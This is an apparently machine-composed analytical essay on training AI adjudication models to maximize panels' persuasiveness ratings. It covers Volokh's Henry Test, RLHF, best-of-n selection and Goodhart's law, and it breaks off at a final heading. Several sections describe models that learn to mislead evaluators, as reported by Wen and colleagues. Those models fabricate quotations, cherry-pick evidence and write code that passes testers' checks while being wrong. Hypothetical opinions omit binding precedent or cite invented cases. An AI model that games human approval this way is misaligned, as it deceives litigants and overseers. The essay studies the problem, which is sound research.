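# Training AI judges to maximize evaluators' persuasiveness ratings

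## What is the persuasion test, and how would it become a training target?

An adjudication model is an AI model that decides a legal dispute and writes an opinion supporting its ruling. The American Arbitration Association already runs a service close to this for private arbitration, in which the AI leads and a human reviews and validates its output, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*. Anyone who wants to let such a model rule on its own needs a way to tell whether it is good enough.

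Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, proposed the persuasion test in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), a thought experiment written before the technology existed. He argued that courts should accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuade a panel of legal experts at least as often as human judges' opinions do. He intended the test for a finished program, but a developer who knows what it measures can train a model to score well on it, and developers of language models already have standard methods for training on human approval. How much a pass would mean after such training depends on what the panel rates and what its ratings leave out.

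### The Henry Test

Volokh calls his examination the Modified John Henry Test, or Henry Test, after the railroad worker of American folklore who beat a steam drill in a race. In its general form, a computer program competes against perhaps ten average performers in some field, with each contestant completing ten tasks. If the results can't be measured objectively, a panel of about ten recognised experts evaluates all the work without knowing which pieces the program produced. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. With exactly ten human performers and ten experts, the panel would evaluate 110 pieces of work in 1,100 readings, a heavy but not unreasonable load for ten retired judges.

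Volokh deliberately uses the average as the standard. John Henry beat the steam drill, but the railroad could not hire a whole crew of John Henrys, so the drill only had to beat the crew the railroad could hire. The relevant average depends on the job. An AI candidate for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges, the usual candidates, while a trial-court program would face an easier comparison. Volokh leaves the voting rule open, so a cautious court system could require a supermajority of the panel.

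For judges, the panel rates written opinions. He thinks a ruling alone would not be enough, because an AI has no personal record of integrity that might lead people to trust it, so they have only its written justification to rely on. He doesn't care how the program arrives at the opinion, and says the opinion need not accurately explain why the program reached its result. He adds that human judges often can't say with confidence why they decided as they did.

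Volokh imagines the AI first writing briefs for lawyers, then drafting opinions for a human judge, and finally, if it passes the test, being promoted to judge, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. He describes the promotion as a switch from retail to wholesale evaluation. Somebody checks each draft before the promotion, but the single evaluation at that stage replaces later checks, so a kind of error that the panel missed could recur in every similar case the program decides.

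Volokh wants the panel's persuasiveness rating to record whether the opinion led each member to agree with its ruling. Most lawyers have at some point called an argument persuasive because they admired its craft, while still thinking the other side should win. Volokh excludes that sort of praise, which makes the rating stricter than a score for style. He doesn't require a change of mind, so a reader who finds the case easy and agrees at once counts as persuaded just as much as one whom the opinion had to win over. A panel member who gives a high rating therefore believes the ruling is right, and much of Volokh's argument depends on that.

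### Persuasion in place of correctness

Volokh would have evaluators rate whether the AI's opinions are persuasive, rather than whether its rulings are correct, because people disagree about what is correct, fair or wise. Even a single observer will often say that several positions on the same question are defensible. Legal Realists, who doubt that legal materials dictate outcomes, would question whether many cases have a right answer at all. Yet each evaluator can still report whether an opinion persuaded them, including on judgment calls about what was reasonable or what sentence was proper. The rating reflects all these considerations without anyone having to settle the right answer beforehand. Volokh points out that in ordinary litigation, too, the side that persuades the judge wins, even when no one can prove that the winning answer was correct.

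In Reason's *Chief Justice Robots*, a blog post presenting the essay, he reduced the position to one empirical question, namely whether AI judges reliably produce opinions that persuade the people chosen to evaluate them. (He proposes a separate test for fact-finding, where the organisers know the truth in advance.)

He acknowledges that persuasion has a bad reputation, and quotes Cicero on the harm that eloquence does without wisdom. He replies first that the panel would consist of retired judges, who have spent decades listening to trained persuaders and should be good at spotting arguments that make legal sense and discarding improper appeals to emotion. Second, he argues that if the panel is actually persuaded, its members have accepted the reasoning, and he asks what more anyone could reasonably want from an opinion.

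The reply about retired judges is a factual claim, and the evidence on it is mixed at best. Volokh cites research by Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie reporting that judges' emotional reactions to litigants often materially influence their decisions in ways that the legal rules would not authorize. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant looked and in whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings and sympathy did not. The human judges appeared easier to sway with "legally irrelevant" factors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. Thirty-one judges deciding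 one unusual appeal is weak evidence about how retired judges would rate opinions. Still, if the pattern holds, an AI judge might start out indifferent to sympathy and lose that indifference by learning what human judges rate highly.

Volokh's other reply is harder to assess because it is close to true by definition. If the considered agreement of good evaluators is the only standard, an opinion can do no more than win that agreement. Volokh grants that evaluators have hidden biases and fall for fallacies, but says that without a truly objective metric, the best anyone can do is pick evaluators they trust. He concedes more about opinions that rest on predictions, such as how people would react to a new legal rule, because a program's success there might simply reflect the evaluators' own errors of foresight. He still regards the test as the best available. But his concession implies that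 a panel can find a wrong prediction convincing, and the same must be true of any other part of a case that has a correct answer independent of the panel's view.

### Cases with an answer and cases without one

From here on, a ruling is *correct* when it agrees with an answer that doesn't depend on what the panel thinks of the opinion. This definition is deliberately limited to cases that have such an answer.

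Some legal questions plainly have answers that can be checked. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. Lawfare reports that a growing database lists more than 1,800 legal decisions worldwide that discuss alleged or established AI hallucinations, such as invented authorities, and that one federal judge's order attributed made-up quotations to the defendants and described motions to dismiss as denied when the court had granted them. Once the court knows which rule applies, it can work out a filing deadline by counting days. A controlling precedent, meaning a decision by a higher court that binds the court hearing the case, settles the question it decided. Lawyers can still argue about whether the precedent covers the facts, but in many cases there is no serious argument to make. The federal appeals court for the western United States uses the label "one-weight" for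 cases that typically raise one or two issues on which it already has directly controlling authority.

Contested cases have no answer key. Competent judges who know all the relevant law will disagree about whether a driver's conduct was reasonable, or whether a piece of evidence risks so much unfair prejudice that the jury shouldn't see it. Volokh's argument is strong for these cases, and a model that wins the agreement of a well-chosen panel may be doing as well as anybody could ask. But he uses the same rating for cases that do have an answer key. He considers using one only when he discusses AI arbitrators, where he suggests that a consumer group and a business group could agree on test cases and on the correct results, or ranges of results, before looking at what the program does.

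Experts can rate work highly overall and still find more mistakes in it than in other work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports something like a Henry Test for scientific peer review, in which 45 scientists compared AI-written and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. They judged OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to match or exceed the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers and the lowest-rated one on 73.4%. The AI reviewers raised significant issues more often than the best human reviewer of a paper, but more of what they raised was factually wrong. A peer review isn't a legal opinion, and the experts in this study caught the errors, but the result shows that overall quality and correctness are separate measurements, even when the same experts make both.

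A hypothetical lawsuit illustrates the gap. A badly injured plaintiff spends months in settlement talks with the defendant. The talks collapse, she sues two days after the legal deadline, and the defendant asks the court to dismiss the case. A controlling appellate decision says that settlement talks do not pause the deadline, and nothing else in the record could excuse the delay. Dismissal is therefore the correct ruling, even though it is unpleasant.

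An opinion that lets the suit go ahead might describe her injuries and her good faith in negotiating. It might explain that deadlines exist to protect defendants from stale claims, and that this defendant knew all about the claim and lost nothing from the two-day delay. All of this can be true, but the opinion never mentions the appellate decision. A panel member who doesn't know that decision and reads only the opinion could easily sincerely agree with the ruling. Decades of practice at resisting emotional appeals would help with the paragraph about her injuries, but would do little to reveal a missing citation. In an ordinary court, the defendant's lawyer would bring up the decision. Volokh suggests that AI judges might make lawyers' briefs unnecessary, which would remove the person with the strongest reason to point out what the opinion left out.

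### The selection rule

So far the rating has only been a way to grade opinions. In Volokh's design it also chooses the ruling.

He first suggests that a human judge could ask the AI for a separate opinion supporting each possible outcome, read them all, and adopt whichever one persuades. He then argues that a program that can write persuasive briefs can presumably also predict, with considerable though imperfect accuracy, which of several briefs will persuade. So the AI can write an opinion for every plausible outcome, score each on his "likely persuasion meter", and submit the one that scores highest.

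A footnote gives the formula. Let $R$ be the set of results available in the case. Let $P(o)$ be the persuasiveness of an opinion $o$ to a particular group of evaluators, and let $M(r)$ be the most persuasive opinion that supports result $r$. The program then picks a result $a$ in $R$ such that no other result $b$ in $R$ has

$$P(M(b)) > P(M(a)),$$

and it issues the opinion $M(a)$. In words: write the best possible opinion for each side, and rule for the side whose best opinion is more persuasive.

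It helps to unpack $M(r)$. Write $O_r$ for all the opinions the program could write in support of $r$. By definition, $M(r)$ is the one with the highest $P$ in that set. The rating of the opinion that the program finally issues is therefore

$$P(M(a)) = \max_{r \in R}\ \max_{o \in O_r} P(o).$$

The two maximizations are equivalent to a single maximization over every opinion for every result. The expression has no term for the law. Legal rules can affect the outcome only by changing $P$, because evaluators tend to reject opinions that break rules they know about, or by changing $R$, if somebody removes the results that the law forbids. Removing those results requires already knowing which ones are wrong.

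In the late-filing case, $R$ has two members, dismiss and allow. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the best opinion for dismissal would persuade seven of ten panel members. An opinion that allows the suit and openly struggles with the appellate decision would persuade only two, while one that allows the suit but omits the decision would persuade eight. $M$ picks the most persuasive opinion for each ruling, so $M(\text{allow})$ is the one that omits the decision, and the rule allows the suit by eight to seven. If enough panel members had known about the appellate decision, that opinion would have persuaded only about two, and the same rule would have dismissed the suit.

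Even without training, a program that follows the footnote searches for the highest rating every time it decides a case, including the first. A conscientious human clerk might also write as persuasively as possible, but would normally do so after settling on a view of the law, which amounts to maximizing $P$ within one $O_r$. Under Volokh's rule, persuasiveness also determines $r$. He would probably answer that this picture of the clerk is flattering, and that people too reach a result first and find the justification later. That may be true, but a human judge who rationalizes has usually not compared the best available rationalization for each side and chosen the stronger one.

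The program can't consult the panel about every draft, so in operation it maximizes the meter's prediction of $P$ rather than $P$ itself. Volokh describes the component that compares two opinions for likely persuasiveness as a "slight extra complexity" beyond the brief-writing software. Machine-learning engineers routinely build such components and train models on their output.

### Examination, selection, training

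The panel's ratings can affect a model in three ways, which differ in how strongly they push it towards a high score.

In a *single examination*, the developer builds the model by other means, the panel rates its opinions once, and the model passes or fails. The ratings change nothing inside it. This is the use that Volokh mostly has in mind, and the one for which his argument works best. (A model that follows his selection rule is, of course, already aiming at the rating on its own account.)

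*Selection among candidates* means that the panel rates many models and the court system keeps the one with the highest rating. Volokh expects this too. He foresees several vendors with rival programs and suggests rerunning the Henry Test about every three years on the versions then available. Developers may honestly try to get the law right, but models that happen to have persuasive habits, good or bad, will still be kept more often. The effect is probably small with three vendors. Selection is much stronger if a single company tests thousands of internal versions on a simulated panel, and outsiders would see only the winning version.

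In *direct training*, the ratings alter the model itself. Volokh comes close to this in his discussion of prejudice, where evaluators give the program pairs of cases that differ only in a witness's demographic traits. If the rulings differ and the program's explanation doesn't persuade the evaluators, the designers can tweak the program. This is a slow, manual feedback loop, and automating it would require no new kind of data. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that companies that ask users to choose between two answers may use the choices to train future models or only to evaluate existing ones, depending on the application. Panel ratings could also be used for either purpose.

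### How training on ratings works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model that predicts their ratings, rate highly. Lambert divides it into three steps. The developer starts with a language model that can follow instructions, which here would mean one that can read a case file and write a competent opinion. People then compare the model's outputs, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict human ratings. Finally, the first model writes many new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring text more likely.

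Training uses a reward model because human readers have limited time and the model can score a draft in moments. The ten-by-ten Henry Test already takes 1,100 readings, and training can involve scoring far more drafts. No panel of retired judges would read them all, and collecting preference data can cost a developer hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

It usually learns from pairs. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, an annotator sees a query $x$ and two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks one. Researchers commonly model that choice with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each answer a score $s$ and sets

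$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{s(x,y_1)}}{e^{s(x,y_1)} + e^{s(x,y_2)}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will prefer each one half the time. With a one-point lead, it predicts that they will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For a Henry Test, the developer could ask panel members which of two opinions persuades them more, or could ask whether each opinion persuaded them and train the reward model to predict a yes. Either way, the reward model assigns one number to each draft, as Volokh's persuasion meter has to do.

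Only differences between scores enter the formula, so no particular score means "correct". Lambert notes that the answer people choose is often not correct in any absolute sense, just better than the alternative on the screen. Both answers may be wrong, and the model still learns from the comparison. Suppose a panel member compares two opinions that both let the late suit go ahead. The first discusses the appellate decision awkwardly, and the second reads more smoothly because it leaves the decision out. If the panel member chooses the second, the reward model learns to favour omissions slightly more, and the data don't record that both rulings are mistaken.

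In the last step, the model drafts several opinions in a case, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and the algorithm changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what it writes) to make the better-scoring drafts more probable and the worse ones less so. The cycle then repeats with new drafts. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective", a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and says that the process therefore needs restraints to keep the optimization from going too far. Measures tend to become less reliable once they are targets, which is known as Goodhart's law. Where software can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correct answers directly. Software can check whether a citation exists, but it can't check whether most rulings are correct.

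A developer can use a reward model without changing the first model. In *best-of-n selection*, the model writes $n$ drafts, the reward model scores each one, and the system issues the draft with the highest score. If some drafts dismiss the late suit and others allow it, these scores determine the outcome of the case. This is Volokh's selection rule applied to a finite number of drafts instead of all possible ones, with a trained reward model in place of the meter. Volokh describes a similar machine, "Judge Robby", which might generate millions of possible opinions and screen them with an algorithm. But Robby's algorithm compares each opinion with the binding precedents on the issue, so it should reject the opinion allowing the late suit. A screen that predicts the panel's agreement would reject that opinion only if it had learned to do so from the panel's past ratings.

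With best-of-n, an auditor could read the ninety-nine rejected drafts and notice that the ones citing the appellate decision kept scoring lower. A developer can also train the model to imitate the winning drafts, or run the full reinforcement-learning procedure, and this training builds the preference for high-scoring opinions into the model itself. Such a model may leave out the citation on its first attempt, so there would be no better draft to compare it with.

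## Why might harder optimization favour the wrong ruling?

A model trained on persuasiveness ratings will usually get better at earning them. Whether its rulings also improve depends on which drafts earn the highest ratings. If nearly all of those drafts reach the correct result, a developer can search and train as hard as the budget allows, but if some wrong rulings rate higher still, more search and training will make the model more likely to produce them.

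In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", an idea now known as Goodhart's law. Here the regularity is that opinions that persuade experts mostly reach the right result, and the pressure comes from optimizing for higher ratings. The law doesn't explain how the collapse happens, or when it doesn't happen.

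### Four ways for a rating to come apart from merit

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because a rating reflects merit plus some noise. The top-rated draft out of a hundred is probably good, but it is probably also lucky. It may have happened to open with the point that this reader cares about. Its merit will then be lower than its rating suggests, as happens with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the ratings are can discount them accordingly. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether Goodhart's original law was about this at all. Simple noise doesn't make the winning opinion worse than one picked at random.

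*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes drafts beyond the range in which anyone observed the link between rating and merit. Suppose opinions that discuss twenty authorities have persuaded panels more often than opinions that discuss five, because thorough opinions tend to be right. A reward model that extended this trend in a straight line would rate an opinion citing two hundred higher still, even if most were irrelevant. The link itself can also change. When human judges write after hearing both sides, they usually leave out contrary authority because none exists, but a draft optimized for its rating may leave it out because mentioning it lowered the score.

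*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a sign of quality without changing its cause. Careful judges often concede the losing side's best point, so readers reasonably take a concession as evidence of care. A developer who trains the model to insert concessions adds that evidence without making the model's reasoning more careful.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a vendor that gets paid only if its program passes the Henry Test might notice that panel members never check quotations against the trial record, and let the program misquote the record.

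### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A draft has a legal merit of 1 if it reaches the correct ruling and 0 if it reaches the wrong one. Its rating is

$$\text{rating} = \text{merit} + \text{presentation effect},$$

where the presentation effect is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0. It covers everything that moves the reader apart from the merits, and since its mean is 0, correct rulings rate one point higher on average. Following Volokh's selection rule, the model writes $n$ drafts for each ruling, keeps the best-rated draft on each side, and issues whichever of the two rates higher.

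How often the wrong ruling wins depends on the standard deviation of the presentation effect, meaning its typical size:

| Standard deviation | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for both rulings | 36% | 27% | 20% |
| 1 for the correct ruling, 2 for the wrong one | 33% | 65% | 96% |

In the first row, more search helps. The largest of ten presentation effects averages about 3.1, and the largest of a hundred about 5.0, but both sides gain equally on average, so the correct side keeps its one-point lead. The largest of a hundred also varies less from case to case than the effect of a single draft, so the correct side wins more often with the same lead. The improvement is slow, and even with 10,000 drafts per ruling, the wrong side would still win about 12% of the time.

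In the second row, extra drafts raise the wrong side's best rating more than the correct side's. With ten drafts each, the best correct draft averages a rating of about 2.5 and the best wrong draft about 3.1. With a hundred, the averages are 3.5 and 5.0. The wrong side's average overtakes the correct side's at four drafts. At $n = 1$ this row looks slightly safer than the first, so a developer who tested the model one draft at a time would see no warning.

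Direct training can go the same way. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and they measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero when two models give every text the same probability. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the ideal trained model multiplies each draft's original probability by $e^{\text{rating}/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Say the starting model is equally likely to write for either side, and let $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_c$ be the standard deviations for wrong and correct rulings. The odds of a wrong ruling after training are then

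$$\exp\left(\frac{\sigma_w^2 - \sigma_c^2}{2\beta^2} - \frac{1}{\beta}\right).$$

With standard deviations of 2 and 1, a strong penalty ($\beta = 3$) lowers the share of wrong rulings from 50% to 46%. Relaxing it to $\beta = 1$ raises the share to 62%, and $\beta = 0.5$ raises it to 98%. With equal standard deviations, the first term vanishes and relaxing the penalty only lowers the share. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same effect more generally, splitting a reward into a true part and a spurious part and finding that the spurious part can dominate as the penalty shrinks. In one of its examples, training lowers the rate of truly acceptable outputs even though the reward had looked predictive.

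The damage in this example comes entirely from the uneven spread. Wrong rulings start one point behind in both rows of the table, but they win in the second because presentation can raise their ratings more than it can raise those of correct rulings.

### Do wrong rulings leave more room for embellishment?

In the late-filing case, the wrong ruling plausibly gives the model more ways to raise its rating. Every competent draft that dismisses the suit relies on the same appellate decision, so these drafts differ mainly in tone and organization. Drafts that allow the suit vary far more. Some confront the decision, some omit it, and one that cites an invented later case overruling it might get the highest rating if nobody looks the case up. The model could invent authority for the correct side too, but that side already has a real decision in its favour and gains less from a fake one. Selecting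 facts also helps the wrong side more, because the injuries and the good-faith negotiations can draw the reader's attention away from the deadline.

A decent argument on the other side is that the truth is easier to support consistently. An opinion for the correct ruling can set out the dates and quote the statute without contradicting itself. An opinion for the wrong ruling has to leave out the same facts throughout, because if its procedural history gives the dates of the injury and the filing, an attentive reader can count the days and notice the error. Each invented citation adds another chance of being caught, and a panel member who catches one will probably distrust the whole opinion.

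Only the top of each rating distribution matters, because the program never issues a draft with a terrible rating, so overall spread isn't quite the right thing to measure. If the panel catches most embellished drafts, some wrong rulings will get terrible ratings, which widens their spread but does no harm. A normal distribution can't represent a spread that widens only at the bottom, since widening it stretches both ends equally. Supporters of debate hope that an opponent with a reason to expose omissions would lower the top ratings of wrong rulings in particular.

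The nearest measurements come from mathematics and programming. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse best-of-n selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. They prove that, if both kinds of score follow normal distributions and the wrong answers' scores have the wider spread, the chance of selecting a correct answer falls to zero as $n$ grows. This happens no matter how far ahead correct answers are on average. (Their model draws all $n$ answers from one pool, instead of $n$ for each side, but the condition is the same.) The crossover comes at roughly

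$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ are the average scores of correct and wrong answers. The approximation is poor for small $n$, but it shows how much a good average lead can buy. If the spreads differ by one point, a lead of three points delays the crossover to about 90 drafts, and a lead of four points delays it to about 3,000.

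Yano and colleagues then tested six real reward models on answers from 2,878 problem-model pairs, in each of which the model had attempted the problem 10,000 times. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, but wrong answers often had the larger variance. When both are true, searching over more answers helps at first but eventually hurts.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that actual failures were rare. It examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers per problem. The top-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than the average answer in only six combinations, all involving the same code-writing task. One reward model in that group did best when choosing between two answers, and accuracy had fallen by about six percentage points when it chose among 32. Three others made the results worse with any selection at all,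 and the largest loss was 17 points.

These two findings are compatible. A wider spread among wrong answers produces a failure only once $n$ is large enough, and 32 answers may be too few. Gui and colleagues warn that a curve that rises throughout the tested range does not show what happens with more drafts. Best-of-n with 64 drafts picks from the top 1% or so about half the time, and a defect confined to that 1% barely affects a reward model's average accuracy. In Gui and colleagues' data, however, ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as a statistic designed to measure only the top drafts, so the usual checks detect such failures better than this argument implies.

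In one experiment, a reward model that saw answers to maths problems without the questions did best with 4 drafts and lost about six points of correctness by 256. When the researchers kept the usual format and only masked the question, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. The change in format may have caused the failure, so I wouldn't use the experiment as evidence about panels that read an opinion without the case file.

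The wrong answers in these experiments are mostly mistakes by a model that was trying to solve the problem, whereas Volokh's program would argue for the wrong outcome on purpose. I expect deliberate advocacy to produce more impressive wrong drafts than honest mistakes do, so the rarity of failures in Gui and colleagues' data is less reassuring for adjudication than for mathematics.

### When rating errors are heavy-tailed

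Search can also stop helping when neither side has any advantage in presentation. Whether it does depends on how quickly very large rating errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The normal distribution is light-tailed. If rating errors were heavy-tailed, a few drafts would get ratings far out of proportion to their merit.

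Suppose the presentation effect in the illustration has a standard deviation of 2 for both correct and wrong rulings, and a draft is rated 30. The presentation effect was 29 if the ruling is correct and 30 if it is wrong. Under a normal distribution, an effect of 29 is about 1,600 times likelier than one of 30, so the ruling is almost certainly correct. Under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example, scaled to the same standard deviation, an effect of 29 is only about 14% likelier. In that case, one point of merit hardly helps to explain such an extreme rating, and it helps even less at higher ratings.

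With this heavy-tailed effect, the wrong ruling wins about 31% of the time when the model writes one draft for each side and about 44% of the time when it writes a thousand for each. The figure approaches 50% as the number of drafts grows, even though both sides have identical presentation effects throughout.

Gui and colleagues prove the general version for merit that has an upper limit. If errors are normal, more drafts keep improving the result. If they follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exactly exponentially, the benefit levels off. In the illustration, the wrong ruling would win about 33% of the time with one draft per side and still about 33% with unlimited drafts. If errors are heavy-tailed, average merit eventually returns to what it would be without selection. All three results assume that the error doesn't depend on merit. If the error is normal but widest for the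 worst drafts, selecting from many drafts can do worse than choosing one at random, as in the second row of the table.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether the KL penalty protects direct training from such errors. They treat the reward as true utility plus error and prove that, when the reward is heavy-tailed, some trained models earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. In their construction, the model behaves as before except that, with probability of about $c/t$, it writes something with a reward above $t$. This raises the average reward by about $c$, however large $t$ is. As $t$ grows, the change affects fewer outputs, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

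An adjudication model could write one opinion in a thousand that gets an absurd score of 5,000 and leave the other 999 unchanged. The average score would rise by about five points with almost no increase in the penalty, and the rulings would be essentially the same as before training. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, which is a strong term for a model that is roughly as good as the one training started from. They also say that such models are one family of high scorers, and that real training need not produce them.

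The theorem about high reward at low KL doesn't require error and utility to be independent, but Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result does. If error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes true utility grow without bound. Independence is a demanding condition, and they show how easily the guarantee fails without it. In their counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of utility and is never heavy-tailed, but it is large for mediocre outputs and absent for very good and very bad ones. Selecting for ever-higher reward then brings utility back to the average, because only mediocre outputs can receive the highest scores.

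*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that best-of-n selection avoids the severe form of this problem for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones. With $n$ drafts, the expected reward can grow only about as fast as a power of $\log n$, so it can't become enormous while the model stays close to where it started. This limits the rating but doesn't guarantee any gain in merit, which can still fade in the way Gui and colleagues describe.

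*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which too much optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to cases where the rating's error depends on the goal. In one case, the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. As selection gets stricter, the rating gradually stops predicting which of the top-rated items are better, but those items keep improving as a group, so the paper calls this case benign. In another case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger where the goal is lower, and optimization drives the goal to its minimum. An AI judge would be in this second case if evaluators' most extreme overratings went mainly to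 its worst opinions.

Ratings from a Henry Test panel can't be heavy-tailed, because at most ten out of ten members can be persuaded. A reward model's score usually has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophic result in training. But rescaling every score to between 0 and 1 doesn't help with best-of-n selection. Gui and colleagues point out that this method uses only the ranking of the drafts, so it would still choose the same one.

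So far, heavy tails seem to be a possible explanation rather than an established one. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails, though one model gave ambiguous results on random text. A search for text that would earn extreme scores found only modest gains. Both models were small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. But other researchers had already measured a fall in true quality under heavy optimization, which light-tailed errors can't explain if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors aren't independent, and that the outputs a reward model overrates most tend to be bad.

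## What have models learned when trained to win human approval?

A reward model's mistakes do little harm in a Henry Test if human readers notice them. A retired judge would reject gibberish, for example, even if the reward model gave it the top score. Training is more dangerous if it produces wrong answers that people also accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used tasks with known answers so that they could count how often people approved wrong ones.

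### Approval rose and correctness didn't

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. Correctness is what the developer wants, and experts with no time limit can in principle establish it. The human reward is the verdict of one evaluator with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that verdict, and the only one the algorithm optimizes. In a Henry Test, these would be the correct ruling, the panel's rating and the reward model's score.

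The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice, so its output somewhat resembled a judge's ruling with a written opinion. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of coding problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. Both models had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of the time.

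For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. A task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and a general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users say which of two models replied better. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train on, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule after watching evaluators check programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The rule's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63) and higher than that between actual correctness and evaluators' verdicts (0.49).

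The evaluators were reasonably skilled. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run the code on inputs they chose. Wen and colleagues had removed careless evaluators in a trial round and paid more for correct verdicts. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

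| Training reward | Change in approval | False positive rate | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The rate therefore rose because the wrong answers became more convincing, not because the mix of questions changed. With the task-specific reward, readers made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

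The evaluators were still making an effort. Readers used their full three minutes on both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for more than 70% of the readers in each setting and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible people didn't drive the result.

An increase of this kind could turn a fail into a pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adjudication model rules correctly in 80% of the cases that have an answer key, and that the panel agrees with 90% of its correct opinions and 30% of its wrong ones. The panel then agrees with 78% of its opinions overall. If training raises agreement with the wrong opinions to 50% and changes nothing else, including the rulings, the total becomes 82%. If human judges average 80%, the model fails before this training and passes after it.

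### How the wrong answers became more convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the chosen answer before training, but afterwards they looked authoritative. When asked about the funding of open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The model also got better at selecting genuine fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Misleading selections are harder to catch than invented evidence because a reader who looks up the quotation will find it.

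Training also stopped the model from contradicting itself. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained model argued for the same wrong answer throughout, and its fallacies about cause and effect were subtler. For these short arguments, at least, training reduced any advantage in consistency that correct answers might have had.

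In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one pair, evaluators rejected a program that passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and accepted one that passed only 26.8%. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. They contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that programmers look for first. Similarly, a legal opinion might cite every source correctly but misstate what happened at trial.

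Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had almost perfectly identified deliberately planted flaws in another model's code, but theirs did little better than guessing on programs from the model they had trained.

### Rewarding the right answer

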